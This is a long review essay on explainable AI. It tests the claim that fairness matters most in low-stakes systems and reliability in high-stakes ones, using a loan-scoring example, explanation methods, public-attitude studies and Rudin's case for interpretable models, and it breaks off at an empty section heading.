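# Where explainability matters most: trust and fairness in low-stakes systems, reliability in high-stakes ones

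## The claim and the terms it uses

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research on how to tell people why a machine-learning system produced a given output. A machine-learning model takes its behaviour from patterns in data rather than following rules that somebody wrote, as an ordinary program does. In a large neural network, those patterns are stored in millions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of reasons. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, lists several purposes for explanations, including helping developers find and fix bugs, helping users decide how far to rely on a system, and helping companies show that they comply with the law.

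A common claim sorts the purposes of explainability by how much is at stake. Kabir, Hasan and colleagues (2021) make this claim in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Smart City Application*, a chapter that surveys machine learning in city services such as transport, healthcare and electricity supply. They write that in all of these services, establishing trust and fairness "matters most in low-risk environments", while robustness and reliability are critical where "machines take over decisions with far-reaching consequences".

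This claim is about emphasis. Two sentences earlier, Kabir and colleagues call causality, robustness, reliability, trust and fairness "valid in all domains", so they do not mean that fairness is irrelevant to self-driving cars or reliability to film recommenders. But they give no argument, example or citation for the division, and their own discussion of healthcare does not fit it well. Diagnosis is among the most consequential uses of AI, yet in that discussion they appeal chiefly to accountability, transparency and the moral responsibility of physicians, and mention reliability only in passing.

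Renkl had earlier written an almost identical sentence in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book that came out of a 2019 seminar at LMU Munich. Kabir and colleagues do not cite it. Renkl limited the claim to industrial settings and thought that explanation in academic research mainly serves to find causes. Renkl's reason for the split was that a bad film suggestion does the viewer almost no harm, whereas a self-driving car that fails to recognise a cyclist may kill someone. An explanation might reveal that the car's model recognises bicycles mainly by their two wheels, and engineers would then know to test it on bicycles whose side bags cover the wheels. According to Renkl, users of film services and social media worry instead about what companies do with their data and how the algorithms keep them watching. This reasoning is short and compares two extreme cases, while most of the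 systems that people argue about lie somewhere between a film recommender and a car.

The list of aims is older than either text. Eulerich (2025), a set of university lecture slides, credits it to 2017 work by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. The list includes fairness, privacy, reliability or robustness, causality and trust, which people can check more easily once a model can explain its decisions. An explanation does not make a system fair or reliable by itself, but it may help someone discover that the system is unfair or unreliable and then change it.

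### What counts as an explanation

The field uses its terms inconsistently. Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, collected definitions from more than a dozen papers and found that some authors treat "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms while others distinguish them sharply. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a different distinction. When a car's engine light comes on, an irregular fuel flow explains the light, but the driver's interpretation is that the car needs a mechanic. Here it is most useful to define "explanation" broadly, as information a person receives about why a system produced an output or how the system behaves in general.

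Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a table of points. Everyone starts with 40 points, gains one for each 1,000 euros of yearly income, loses two for each 1,000 euros of existing debt, and loses ten for each payment missed in the past two years. The bank lends at 60 points or more. An applicant who earns 42,000 euros, owes 9,000 and has missed one payment scores 40 + 42 − 18 − 10 = 54, and the bank turns her down.

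This model is interpretable by design, which means that a person can read and follow its actual decision rule. In a March 2025 draft specification, ISO/IEC noted that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible, even to someone who can inspect them all. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, writes that interpretability comes in degrees and depends on who is reading. Almost anyone can follow a table with four lines, but one with four hundred might make sense to a statistician and not to the loan officer.

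If the bank replaces the table with a neural network that takes in 300 facts about each applicant, it may predict defaults better, but nobody can follow the network's rule. The bank therefore needs a post hoc explanation, which is an account of an opaque model's output produced afterwards, either by a separate method or by the model itself in words. LIME, one of the best-known methods, works by local approximation. It generates variations on the applicant's details, records the network's score for each, and fits a much simpler model to the results. People can read this simpler model, which approximates the network for applicants similar to this one.

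LIME produces a local explanation, which concerns a single decision. A global explanation describes how the model works across all applicants, for instance that missed payments generally count for more than income. The points table gives the bank both without extra work, since the rule is the global explanation and the sum that comes to 54 is the local one.

Many local explanations are feature attributions, which divide a score among the inputs (the "features") that went into it, starting from a baseline. Suppose the average applicant earns 40,000 euros, owes 5,000 and has 0.2 missed payments, which gives an average score of 68. The refused applicant scores 14 points lower. Her income contributes +2 to the difference, her debt −8 and her missed payment −8. SHAP, another common method, presents its results this way, with a baseline, a contribution from each feature and the final prediction.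 The arithmetic is exact for the points table. In a network, the effect of debt may depend on income and many other features, so the method has to make an assumption about how to divide joint effects. Leblanc notes that several methods assume the features are independent of one another, which income and debt clearly are not.

A counterfactual explanation instead describes what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. If her debts had been 6,000 euros, the applicant would have scored exactly 60 and got the loan. Without the missed payment, she would have scored 64. Although both statements are true, only the first is useful to her, because she can pay off debt but cannot undo a missed payment.

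The network poses a further problem because its decision and the explanation come from different processes. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what the model actually relied on. Suppose the network marked the applicant down for her postcode, but the bank's letter cites her debts. Her debts may well be enough to warrant a refusal, but they played no part in this one. In the ISO/IEC draft, a rationale identifies what affected the system's decision, while a justification is information that would suffice for choosing that decision, whatever the system used. Both can count as explanations under the draft, so an unfaithful explanation can still qualify. American credit law is stricter. A regulation that Broniatowski quotes obliges lenders to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor", and a bank can obey it only if it knows what its model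 did. Critics of opaque models rely heavily on measurements of how often post hoc methods fail to describe those factors accurately.

### Trust, reliability and causes

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, which ISO/IEC define as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. A loan officer may trust a bad model because its explanations read well, or ignore a good one because it offers none. *Trust in AI* (2022), a paper that questions how much interpretability contributes to trust, therefore favours calibrating trust over maximising it. The bank should want its loan officers to follow the model when it is right and override it when it is wrong, which is called appropriate reliance. Following the model when it is wrong is overreliance, and an explanation that merely makes people more comfortable can increase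 it.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the base for its other characteristics. If "trust" in the claim means deserved trust, it already includes reliability, so it makes little sense to assign trust to low-stakes systems and reliability to high-stakes ones. The division works better if "trust" means only that users accept the product.

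Leblanc argues that interpretability implies neither reliability nor robustness, but offers people "clarity, not a guarantee" when they debate whether to trust a model. Interpretability doesn't guarantee fairness either. The bank could delete sex and ethnicity from its points table, publish the table, and still disadvantage a minority through the postcode, because variables that look innocent can reveal sensitive information in combination. Detecting this requires comparing outcomes across groups of applicants.

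Reliability also differs from robustness. NIST, following international standards, defines a reliable system as one that performs as required, without failure, for a given period under given conditions. It defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance in a variety of circumstances, including uses its designers did not foresee. The bank's model is reliable if applicants with the same score default at about the same rate from month to month. It is robust if that still holds when some application forms are half-empty or interest rates double.

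Definitions of reliability also vary. The 2017 list of aims, as Eulerich gives it, treats "reliability or robustness" as a single aim, defined as stability under small changes in the input. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make robustness one part of reliability, alongside consistency, predictability and safety. Their measures show how reliability and robustness differ from accuracy. For consistency, they run an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks in several steps) on the same task many times, take its success rate p, and compute (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 because its outcome never varies. For robustness, they divide accuracy under altered conditions by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1, so a fall from 90 per cent to 72 per cent gives 0.8.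 Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

The usual threat to robustness is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, the bank's network may learn from applicants during years of steady employment and then have to score applicants during a recession. Renkl retells a well-known case in which an image classifier mistook some huskies for wolves. An explanation method showed that the classifier was relying on snow in the background, which was a useful sign of wolves in the training pictures but not elsewhere.

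Much of what a model learns is correlation, as when it uses snow in a photo to predict that the animal is a wolf. Causal knowledge concerns what would happen if somebody intervened. Applicants with a landline might repay loans more often, perhaps because they have lived at one address for longer. The bank can use that pattern to predict repayment for as long as it lasts, but installing a landline will not help anyone repay. This makes counterfactual explanations easy to misread. "With a landline, you would have got the loan" is a true statement about the model's score, but it does not describe the applicant's ability to pay.

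In medicine the confusion can be dangerous. Renkl describes a study in which models learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of the prediction would have denied them the treatment that kept them alive. Kabir and colleagues claim too much when they describe interpretability as a key to identifying causal relationships. An explanation can show that a model counts asthma as protective, but it takes someone who knows how the hospital admits patients to see why that is wrong.

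### Two meanings of risk

The claim divides systems into low-risk and high-risk, but "risk" can mean either the severity of physical harm or how seriously a decision affects a person's rights and prospects. NIST uses the first sense when it defines safety by danger to life, health, property or the environment. It asks for the most urgent attention where serious injury or death is possible, and lists fairness as a separate characteristic. *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) uses the second sense, grouping loan approvals and criminal justice with medical diagnosis and robotics as high-stakes. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also groups credit scoring and hiring with diagnosis and autonomous driving. Physical harm cannot be the criterion for these lists, because credit scoring does not physically injure anyone.

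A hiring system shows how much the two senses can differ. If it wrongly rejects an applicant, no one is physically hurt, so by the physical measure its stakes are about as low as the film recommender's. But the applicant may lose a livelihood, and if the system rejects women or older people more often than it should, it breaks the law in thousands of cases. The EU AI Act counts such systems as high-risk. A program that balances the load on a power grid is the opposite case, because its errors could black out a city but it doesn't make decisions about individuals.

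The claim is plausible only if "risk" means physical harm. Hiring is then low-risk, and it sounds right that fairness should matter most there. If risk instead means seriousness for a person's rights, hiring is high-risk, and the claim would put robustness and reliability ahead of fairness where discrimination is the chief complaint. Kabir and colleagues' phrase "far-reaching consequences" fits both meanings. The problem doesn't show up in Renkl's comparison of the film with the cyclist, because each case has the same risk level under either meaning. A use is high-stakes if an error can cause severe harm, and whether that harm is to people's bodies or their rights is a separate question for each system.

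There are four competing views on what explanation is for. The first, which underlies the claim, is that its purpose depends on the stakes. Trust and fairness matter most where errors are minor, and reliability, robustness and causal understanding matter most where errors are severe. The second is that high-stakes models should be interpretable by design, because a post hoc account of an opaque model may not reflect how it works. The third puts proven reliability ahead of explanation. For example, Duran (2023) argues in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* that signs of reliability, such as an algorithm's technical robustness, can justify belief in its output where transparency falls short. The fourth is that institutions owe an explanation to the people they make decisions about, however well the system performs. CSET's examples of such people are a rejected job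 candidate and a bank customer given a low credit limit.

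## The view that the purpose of explanation depends on the stakes

Kabir and colleagues gave no argument for dividing the purposes of explanation by the stakes, and Renkl's argument was only a few sentences long. A better argument comes from safety engineering. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) set out to define safety for all machine-learning systems. Under their definition, designers have an extra problem to solve when errors can cause severe harm.

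### Risk and epistemic uncertainty

The definition comes from earlier work by Möller and Hansson on engineering safety in general. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold. Above that threshold, making a system safe means reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty. Risk is the expected severity of the outcomes when their probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty arises when people lack the knowledge to determine those probabilities. An insurer with a million drivers faces risk, since it knows roughly how many will crash next year, while the first insurer of a new type of aircraft faces epistemic uncertainty. Varshney and Alemzadeh hold that when outcomes fall below the threshold, designers need only reduce risk.

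Machine learning as people normally practise it deals with risk alone. Let X stand for a model's inputs, Y for the true answer and h for the model, so that h(X) is its prediction. A loss function L turns the gap between prediction and truth into a number, for instance by squaring the difference. The model's risk is then

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

where E means the average over all the cases that could arise, weighted by how probable they are. Developers do not know those probabilities, so they minimise the average loss over their training examples instead. With enough examples this average comes close to R(h), provided that the examples come from the same distribution as the cases the model will meet.

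Distribution shift can break that condition, and developers cannot always correct for it because they cannot always find out which distribution their data came from. Even data from the right distribution may contain almost nothing about rare cases. For example, a program that controls a power grid may have learned from ten years of records that include no evening when two main lines failed during a cold spell. Its response to such an evening would depend on assumptions built into that type of model, with no evidence to support them.

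R(h) is also a long-run average, while real systems handle a limited number of cases. Suppose two systems each make, on average, one error per 1,000 decisions. One places a billion adverts, so its observed error rate will be almost exactly 0.1 per cent. The other plans 200 operations and has about an 82 per cent chance of making no errors. If it makes exactly one, its observed error rate is 0.5 per cent, five times the expected rate, and all the harm falls on one patient.

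Another problem is that the loss function measures a distance between numbers, whereas the harm an error does to people can depend on the situation. A demand forecast that is 100 megawatts too low produces the same loss on a mild night, when spare power stations can cover the shortfall, as on the coldest evening of the year, when they cannot. Varshney and Alemzadeh propose letting the loss depend on the input X as well.

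They sort applications into three classes. Cyber-physical systems, such as surgical robots, self-driving cars and the smart grid, connect algorithms to machinery. Decision sciences use algorithms to help people make important decisions about parole, medical treatment or loans. Data products are automated information services such as advertising, media recommendations and spam filters. A company that runs a data product can train on billions of examples and test changes on millions of users, so it has little epistemic uncertainty left. A surgical robot can meet so many combinations of tissue, instrument and surgeon that no training set covers more than a small fraction of them.

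The best support for dividing the purpose of explanation by stakes is Varshney and Alemzadeh's conclusion that the applications with the most harmful errors also tend to be the most uncertain. If they are right, good average performance is least informative about the systems whose errors are worst, and people have a reason to look inside high-stakes models that they don't have for film recommenders. But Varshney and Alemzadeh base the conclusion on a handful of examples and did not measure uncertainty across applications.

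### Why they favour interpretable models

Engineers distinguish removing a hazard, which Varshney and Alemzadeh call inherently safe design, from controlling it. Keeping hydrogen out of an airship removes the hazard, while equipment that stops the hydrogen from igniting only controls it. Engineers can also build in reserves, such as a beam that can carry more than its intended load, or make a system fail safely, as a fuse does. Audits, training and warnings are procedural safeguards.

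The hazard in machine learning is that a model will learn patterns that held in the training data but will not hold in use, or patterns that lead to harmful decisions. Varshney and Alemzadeh propose that developers keep such patterns out either by requiring models that people can interpret, so that someone can notice the patterns and remove them, or by using only features that causally affect the outcome.

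Their own example comes from IBM, where a team predicted which employees would resign within six months. The team used decision trees and turned them into readable rules. Some of the rules relied on contract terms that required people to stay for a fixed period after IBM had bought their company. This pattern predicted well in the old data but would not last. The model would also have scored well by using it on more data from the same years, so the team needed to read the rules to find the problem. Readable rules were not enough for unusual cases, such as an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion and resembled nobody else in the data. The team sent such cases to a human for inspection.

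Varshney and Alemzadeh exclude post hoc explanation from inherently safe design because such an explanation is "not the decision rule that is actually used". If a bank applies LIME to its neural network, the hazardous pattern stays in the network, and the staff watch for it using explanations that may be wrong. A post hoc method can still be useful, as when one revealed that a classifier took snow for a sign of wolves, but it is a safeguard against a hazard that remains, like equipment that stops hydrogen from igniting.

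Anyone who accepts this argument should therefore go further than the division does and want high-stakes models that are interpretable by design, rather than opaque models with explanations. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that such models may score lower on standard accuracy tests. When they wrote, they knew of no self-driving car with an inherently safe design. Engineers were instead considering mechanisms that shut off the self-driving software when it fails or its predictions are uncertain, and then switch to a back-up system or hand control to the driver. Where a machine acts within milliseconds, nobody has time to read an explanation, so its readers must be the engineers who test the machine beforehand or investigate it after a failure.

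### Problems that nobody can fully specify

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) reach a similar position for different reasons in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argue that people need explanations when it is impossible to write down everything they want from a system. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this condition incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty that engineers can quantify. For example, if several sensors give only a rough estimate of a missile's position, engineers can calculate how rough it is and plan accordingly, but they cannot do the same for a requirement that nobody thought to state.

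A system's specification can be incomplete in several ways. Safety engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so they cannot test them all. A lender may want a "fair" model without being able to define fairness precisely, or may define it and overlook an unexpected bias. A clinical program may optimize the wrong goal, selecting the drug that best controls cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep taking it. In each case, an explanation gives people a chance to notice what the specification left out.

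Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that a system does not need explanation if its errors have no significant consequences, or if people have studied and validated it so well in real use that they trust it despite some errors. Their examples are advertising servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. Errors in collision avoidance can be catastrophic, so on this view high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation.

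The two accounts disagree about scarce data. Doshi-Velez and Kim class learning from a small data set as quantifiable uncertainty, which statistics can handle. Varshney and Alemzadeh treat scarce data as a source of epistemic uncertainty and therefore as a safety problem. Error bars are informative only if the sample came from the right population, which is often in doubt for a new high-stakes system. Varshney and Alemzadeh's caution therefore seems the better policy for such systems.

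Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest that the form of an explanation should suit the task. A nurse at a bedside or an operator in a power plant must understand it quickly, while someone investigating discrimination may spend hours on it. Global explanations may be better for finding bias, and local ones for justifying a single decision. They offer these ideas as hypotheses to test, but the ideas suggest a more modest and more plausible version of the division by stakes, in which the task determines who needs an explanation and how long they have to read it.

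### Four systems

An advertising server easily passes both tests. A badly chosen advert does the viewer almost no harm, and the company can measure millions of clicks, so nobody needs an explanation for safety's sake.

The bank's loan model is different. Someone wrongly refused a loan can lose a home or a business. The bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so there is epistemic uncertainty about the kinds of applicants it has always refused. Fairness is also hard to specify in full. The model therefore needs explanation by both tests, and people would use the explanation to look for unfair patterns as well as unreliable ones.

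If a hospital alarm fails to warn nurses that a patient is getting worse, the patient can die. The hospital wants fewer deaths, but the alarm's developers may have trained it to predict transfers to intensive care, which also depend on how many beds are free. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this kind of problem a mismatched objective, and a readable model might help people catch it before the alarm is used on a ward. The nurse who hears the alarm needs a much shorter explanation, perhaps only which vital signs triggered it.

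The tests can lead to different conclusions about a grid controller. Its errors can black out a city, and it can face more combinations of weather, demand and equipment failure than any record contains. If it has run for years without serious trouble, Doshi-Velez and Kim could exempt it from explanation as well validated. Varshney and Alemzadeh would point out that those years may have included very few of the rare events that matter, so much of the uncertainty remains. For a newly installed controller, explanation would be needed under both tests, and its purpose would be to help engineers assess reliability.

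The claim that reliability matters most in high-stakes systems therefore holds up fairly well. The claim that trust and fairness matter most in low-stakes systems is weaker, because neither test requires any explanation for the advertising server, whether to build trust or to check fairness. The remaining argument is by elimination. If errors are harmless, the main reason left to explain a recommendation is that users like to know where it came from. That may justify explanations that win acceptance, but it gives no reason to expect fairness to matter most in these systems.

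### Fairness at high stakes

Varshney and Alemzadeh discuss fairness mainly under loan approval, which they treat as a safety matter. They had studied a model for approving loans that poor people in rural India used to buy solar panels. The application forms included surnames, which strongly indicate religion and caste in that region. Using surnames raised accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the model less fair. Deleting them did not guarantee fairness, since other features might stand in for them, as the bank's postcodes did. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest a safety margin for fairness, like the margin for a beam's strength. They would cap the expected harm to a protected group at, for example, 5/4 of the harm to everyone else.

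At low stakes they do the opposite of what the division predicts. They decline to call it a safety issue when an algorithm shows someone adverts for worse-paid jobs, because the harm is delayed and hypothetical. Their own definition gives a reason to object, since it counts the harm from sets of events as well as from single ones. One poor job advert does a woman little harm, but a system that shows worse jobs to millions of women may do a great deal in total. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) similarly argues that small decisions in public services can add up to systemic bias, though it also predicts that people will care less about fairness in entertainment recommendations. If many small harms do add up, fairness matters for the advertising server because the total harm is large. This is a reason to count the server as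 high-stakes, and it doesn't support the idea that fairness is a concern for systems whose errors are minor.

### What the public wants

Public preferences cannot show which explanations work. They do bear on the claim that different things matter to people at different stakes.

The most careful attempt to find out used citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear expert witnesses before they vote. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two such juries, which met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury sat for five days and had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England. The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donor kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and deciding which offenders to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of the usual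 court procedure. For each use they chose among three systems. One was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its decisions, one was as accurate as the expert and partly explained them, and one was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows.

| Use | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
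|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job screening | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two healthcare scenarios, 86 and 92 per cent of jurors chose the most accurate system, compared with 25 per cent for job screening and 22 per cent for criminal justice. Jurors thought accuracy saved lives and kidneys, and one wrote that stroke patients rarely ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, could use an explanation to do better next time, and jurors didn't think a job had a single "best person" for a more accurate system to find. They also worried more about biased data in hiring and criminal justice, and thought explanations would help people find and challenge the bias. According to the project's web page, HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, most jurors felt AI decisions need no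 explanation where human decisions would not usually get one.

This pattern partly supports the division. Jurors wanted explanations for reasons of fairness where the decision did no physical harm, and cared most about performance where lives were at risk. But criminal justice decisions are not low-stakes, so the pattern supports the division only if "risk" means physical danger. Jurors also gave up explanation to get reliability in medical AI, rather than asking for explanations that would make it more reliable, which fits the third view better than the first. The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. In the healthcare scenarios, jurors heard from people the systems would affect, including a patient waiting for a kidney, while the witnesses on hiring and criminal justice came from the professions that would use the systems.

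Surveys on how much explanation matters have found different results. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants in total. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was that an AI be explainable, "even if it performs accurately", for twenty uses. The median rating on a five-point scale was 5 for parole reviews and 2 for organising pictures. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons then rated the same uses, and both groups rated explainability about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones.

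High-stakes uses differ from low-stakes ones in many other ways, so Nussberger and colleagues next varied the stakes within a single use. Their 84 participants read, for example, about an AI that allocates vaccines, in versions that varied how much depended on the decision and whether vaccine was scarce. High stakes raised the importance of explanation by 0.85 points and scarcity raised it by 0.49, and neither effect depended on the other. Nussberger and colleagues had expected scarcity to matter because people want to check whether a scarce good goes to the right recipients. If explanation served fairness mainly at low stakes, scarcity should have had a smaller effect when the stakes were high, but it did not. The test is indirect, since nobody asked the participants why they wanted explanations.

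The same people might still side with the jurors when they have to choose. In two further studies, Nussberger and colleagues gave 112 and 1,344 participants a slider between a completely accurate AI that explained nothing and a completely explainable one with no accuracy. Average answers fell on the accuracy side by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is surprisingly close to the middle given that one end of the slider was an AI that never got anything right. The preference for accuracy was only slightly stronger at high stakes, and in the larger study the effect of stakes was extremely small (0.06 standard deviations).

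Stakes thus explain little of what the juries found, and a later experiment suggests that the domain explains more. For *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to choose a system for an organisation. The options ran from 75 per cent accuracy with the most transparency to 95 per cent with the least. Each participant considered one high-stakes use, in medicine, hiring, credit or criminal justice. People favoured accuracy more in medicine than in the other domains. Having to justify their choice made no reliable difference.

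Even in medicine, the result depends heavily on the question. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries during 2023. Of those who answered the relevant question, 70.2 per cent preferred an AI with high accuracy and a comprehensible decision path, and 29.8 per cent preferred higher accuracy without one. The patients were not told how much accuracy they would lose, whereas the jurors knew that a full explanation meant doing worse than a human expert, so the survey does not necessarily contradict the juries' preference for accuracy. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, a 2026 review, cites a similar result from a dermatology survey in which patients weighed several features of an AI system against one another. Explainability received 26.6 per cent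 of the weight and accuracy 20.6 per cent, but such weights depend on how large a difference in accuracy the survey offers. The juries' votes are better evidence of what people prefer when the loss of accuracy is large and known, and the patients' answers are better evidence for when it is small or vague.

*How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025) reports a late-2024 survey of 3,513 members of the British public. Of these, 62 per cent thought an explanation should always accompany an AI decision, and only 8 per cent put accuracy first. Concern about transparency did not consistently rise with physical danger. It was chosen as a worry by 57 per cent for driverless cars, 54 per cent for loan assessments and 41 per cent for cancer scans.

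Two surveys from 2026 address fairness more directly, and they support different conclusions. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), just under 100 people per scenario considered trade-offs between bias and accuracy. For prison decisions, 45 chose a highly biased system that made no errors, and 10 chose an unbiased one that made many. The figures were 42 and 16 for mortgages, and 44 and 10 for insurance. These decisions affect people's rights and prospects, so if "risk" covers those, participants ranked accuracy above fairness at high stakes, as the division says they should. However, the comparison includes no low-stakes system, such as a film recommender, so it cannot show that fairness becomes more important as the stakes fall.

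Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did compare high-stakes and low-stakes uses. They asked 150 Americans to rate, from 0 to 5, how strongly various qualities would affect their trust in an AI system, first for high-stakes uses and then for low-stakes ones. When participants named low-stakes uses themselves, they most often chose films and restaurants, much as in Renkl's example. They rated accuracy and reliability 0.65 points higher for high-stakes uses, a clear explanation 0.80 points higher, and correcting errors and biases 0.76 points higher. Yet on the proposed division, correcting errors and biases should have mattered most for low-stakes uses such as films and restaurants.

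## The view that high-stakes models should be understandable by design

Varshney and Alemzadeh preferred readable models because people can find dangerous patterns in them and remove them. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, went further. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations making grave decisions should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that a company keeps secret. The argument has three premises: a post hoc explanation must differ somewhere from the model it explains, that difference is unacceptable when errors are grave, and an equally accurate interpretable model often exists.

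### Rudin's premises

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation were perfect, an organisation could use it to make decisions and discard the original. An organisation that needs both therefore has two models that disagree on some cases. If the imitation agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody can tell from the explanation which people those are.

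A model built to explain another may match its outputs but use different inputs. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin answers that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the simple model can use race to reproduce COMPAS scores even if COMPAS does not.

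Li (2026) proves in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* that distribution shift makes the problem worse. Suppose a simplified explanation's overall error rate is within 0.01 of the model's, but the explanation makes 50 more errors than the model per 100 self-employed applicants. If self-employed applicants replace a fifth of the usual ones, the explanation will make at least 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.09 more errors per applicant than the model, or nine more per hundred. The average error rates that the developer measured beforehand would not have revealed this risk.

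The premise is weaker for explanations that don't imitate the whole model. A counterfactual such as "With debts of 6,000 euros, you would have got the loan" can be exactly true of a neural network. Rudin objects to such counterfactuals for other reasons. The smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from one applicant to the next, and knowing it does not help anyone account for facts the model never received.

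That second objection matters in court, where judges have to account for the seriousness of the current crime themselves because COMPAS ignores it. If the score were readable, they could see the omission and decide how much to add. COMPAS also requires more than 130 entries per defendant. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, independently of one another, about 73 per cent of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain at least one mistake, and few people could spot its effect on a secret score.

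How much the gap matters depends on what people do with the explanation. A judge who relies on a wrong explanation may keep someone in jail, whereas an engineer can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it. Rudin concedes, for example, that even a post hoc explanation would have revealed that a neural network reading chest x-rays relied partly on the word "portable", which marked the type of machine.

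The case for readable models also depends on their not making many more mistakes than black boxes. Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables whose columns mean something to people. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed data set. The team gained much more by reading the results, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. In a 2018 contest on credit risk, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but a readable additive model did just as well and won a prize.

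Rudin also offers a reason to expect such models. The Rashomon set contains every model f whose error is nearly as low as the best one's:

error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. A finite data set often cannot separate the many models that fit it almost equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes some simple ones. Rudin presents this as a suspicion about how often large sets occur, so it still needs testing against data.

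Rudin argues from these premises that the law could forbid deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, says that most people never try to build an interpretable model.

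### Additive models and risk scores

Many of the readable models in this debate are generalised additive models, which have the form

g(E[y]) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome, b₀ is a starting value, and each f turns one feature into a contribution. The function g sets the scale on which the contributions add up. The bank's points table is a simple case, with b₀ = 40 and a straight line each for income, debt and missed payments. An additive model can also use curves. For example, risk might stay flat until age 50 and then climb. Because each curve depends on only one feature, a person can see from its graph how that feature affects every prediction.

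When the outcome is a probability p, g is usually the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose a hospital's model of pneumonia deaths starts at −2.2, a 10 per cent risk. A patient aged 86 gets +0.35 for age and +1 for a very high fever, and the other terms cancel out. The total is −0.85, which is a risk of 1/(1 + e^0.85), or 30 per cent. Developers can also add terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, and display each pair's term as a heat map.

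A risk score is an even smaller model. Rudin's example predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. It adds one point for two or more earlier arrests, another for five or more, one for any arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release. It subtracts one point for being 40 or over. A 22-year-old with three earlier arrests, none under a local ordinance, scores 2, which means a risk of 73.1 per cent. A score of 0 means a risk of 26.9 per cent.

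An algorithm chose those features and points by searching for whole-number points that minimise the prediction error plus a penalty λ for each feature used. A related algorithm builds lists of if-then rules and measures error as the share of people misclassified. With λ at 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule cuts that share by at least one percentage point. The search is hard because there are so many possible rule lists, but it took under a minute on arrest data from Broward County, Florida. The resulting list had three rules, used only age, sex and earlier offences, and was about as accurate as COMPAS.

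### Pneumonia and asthma

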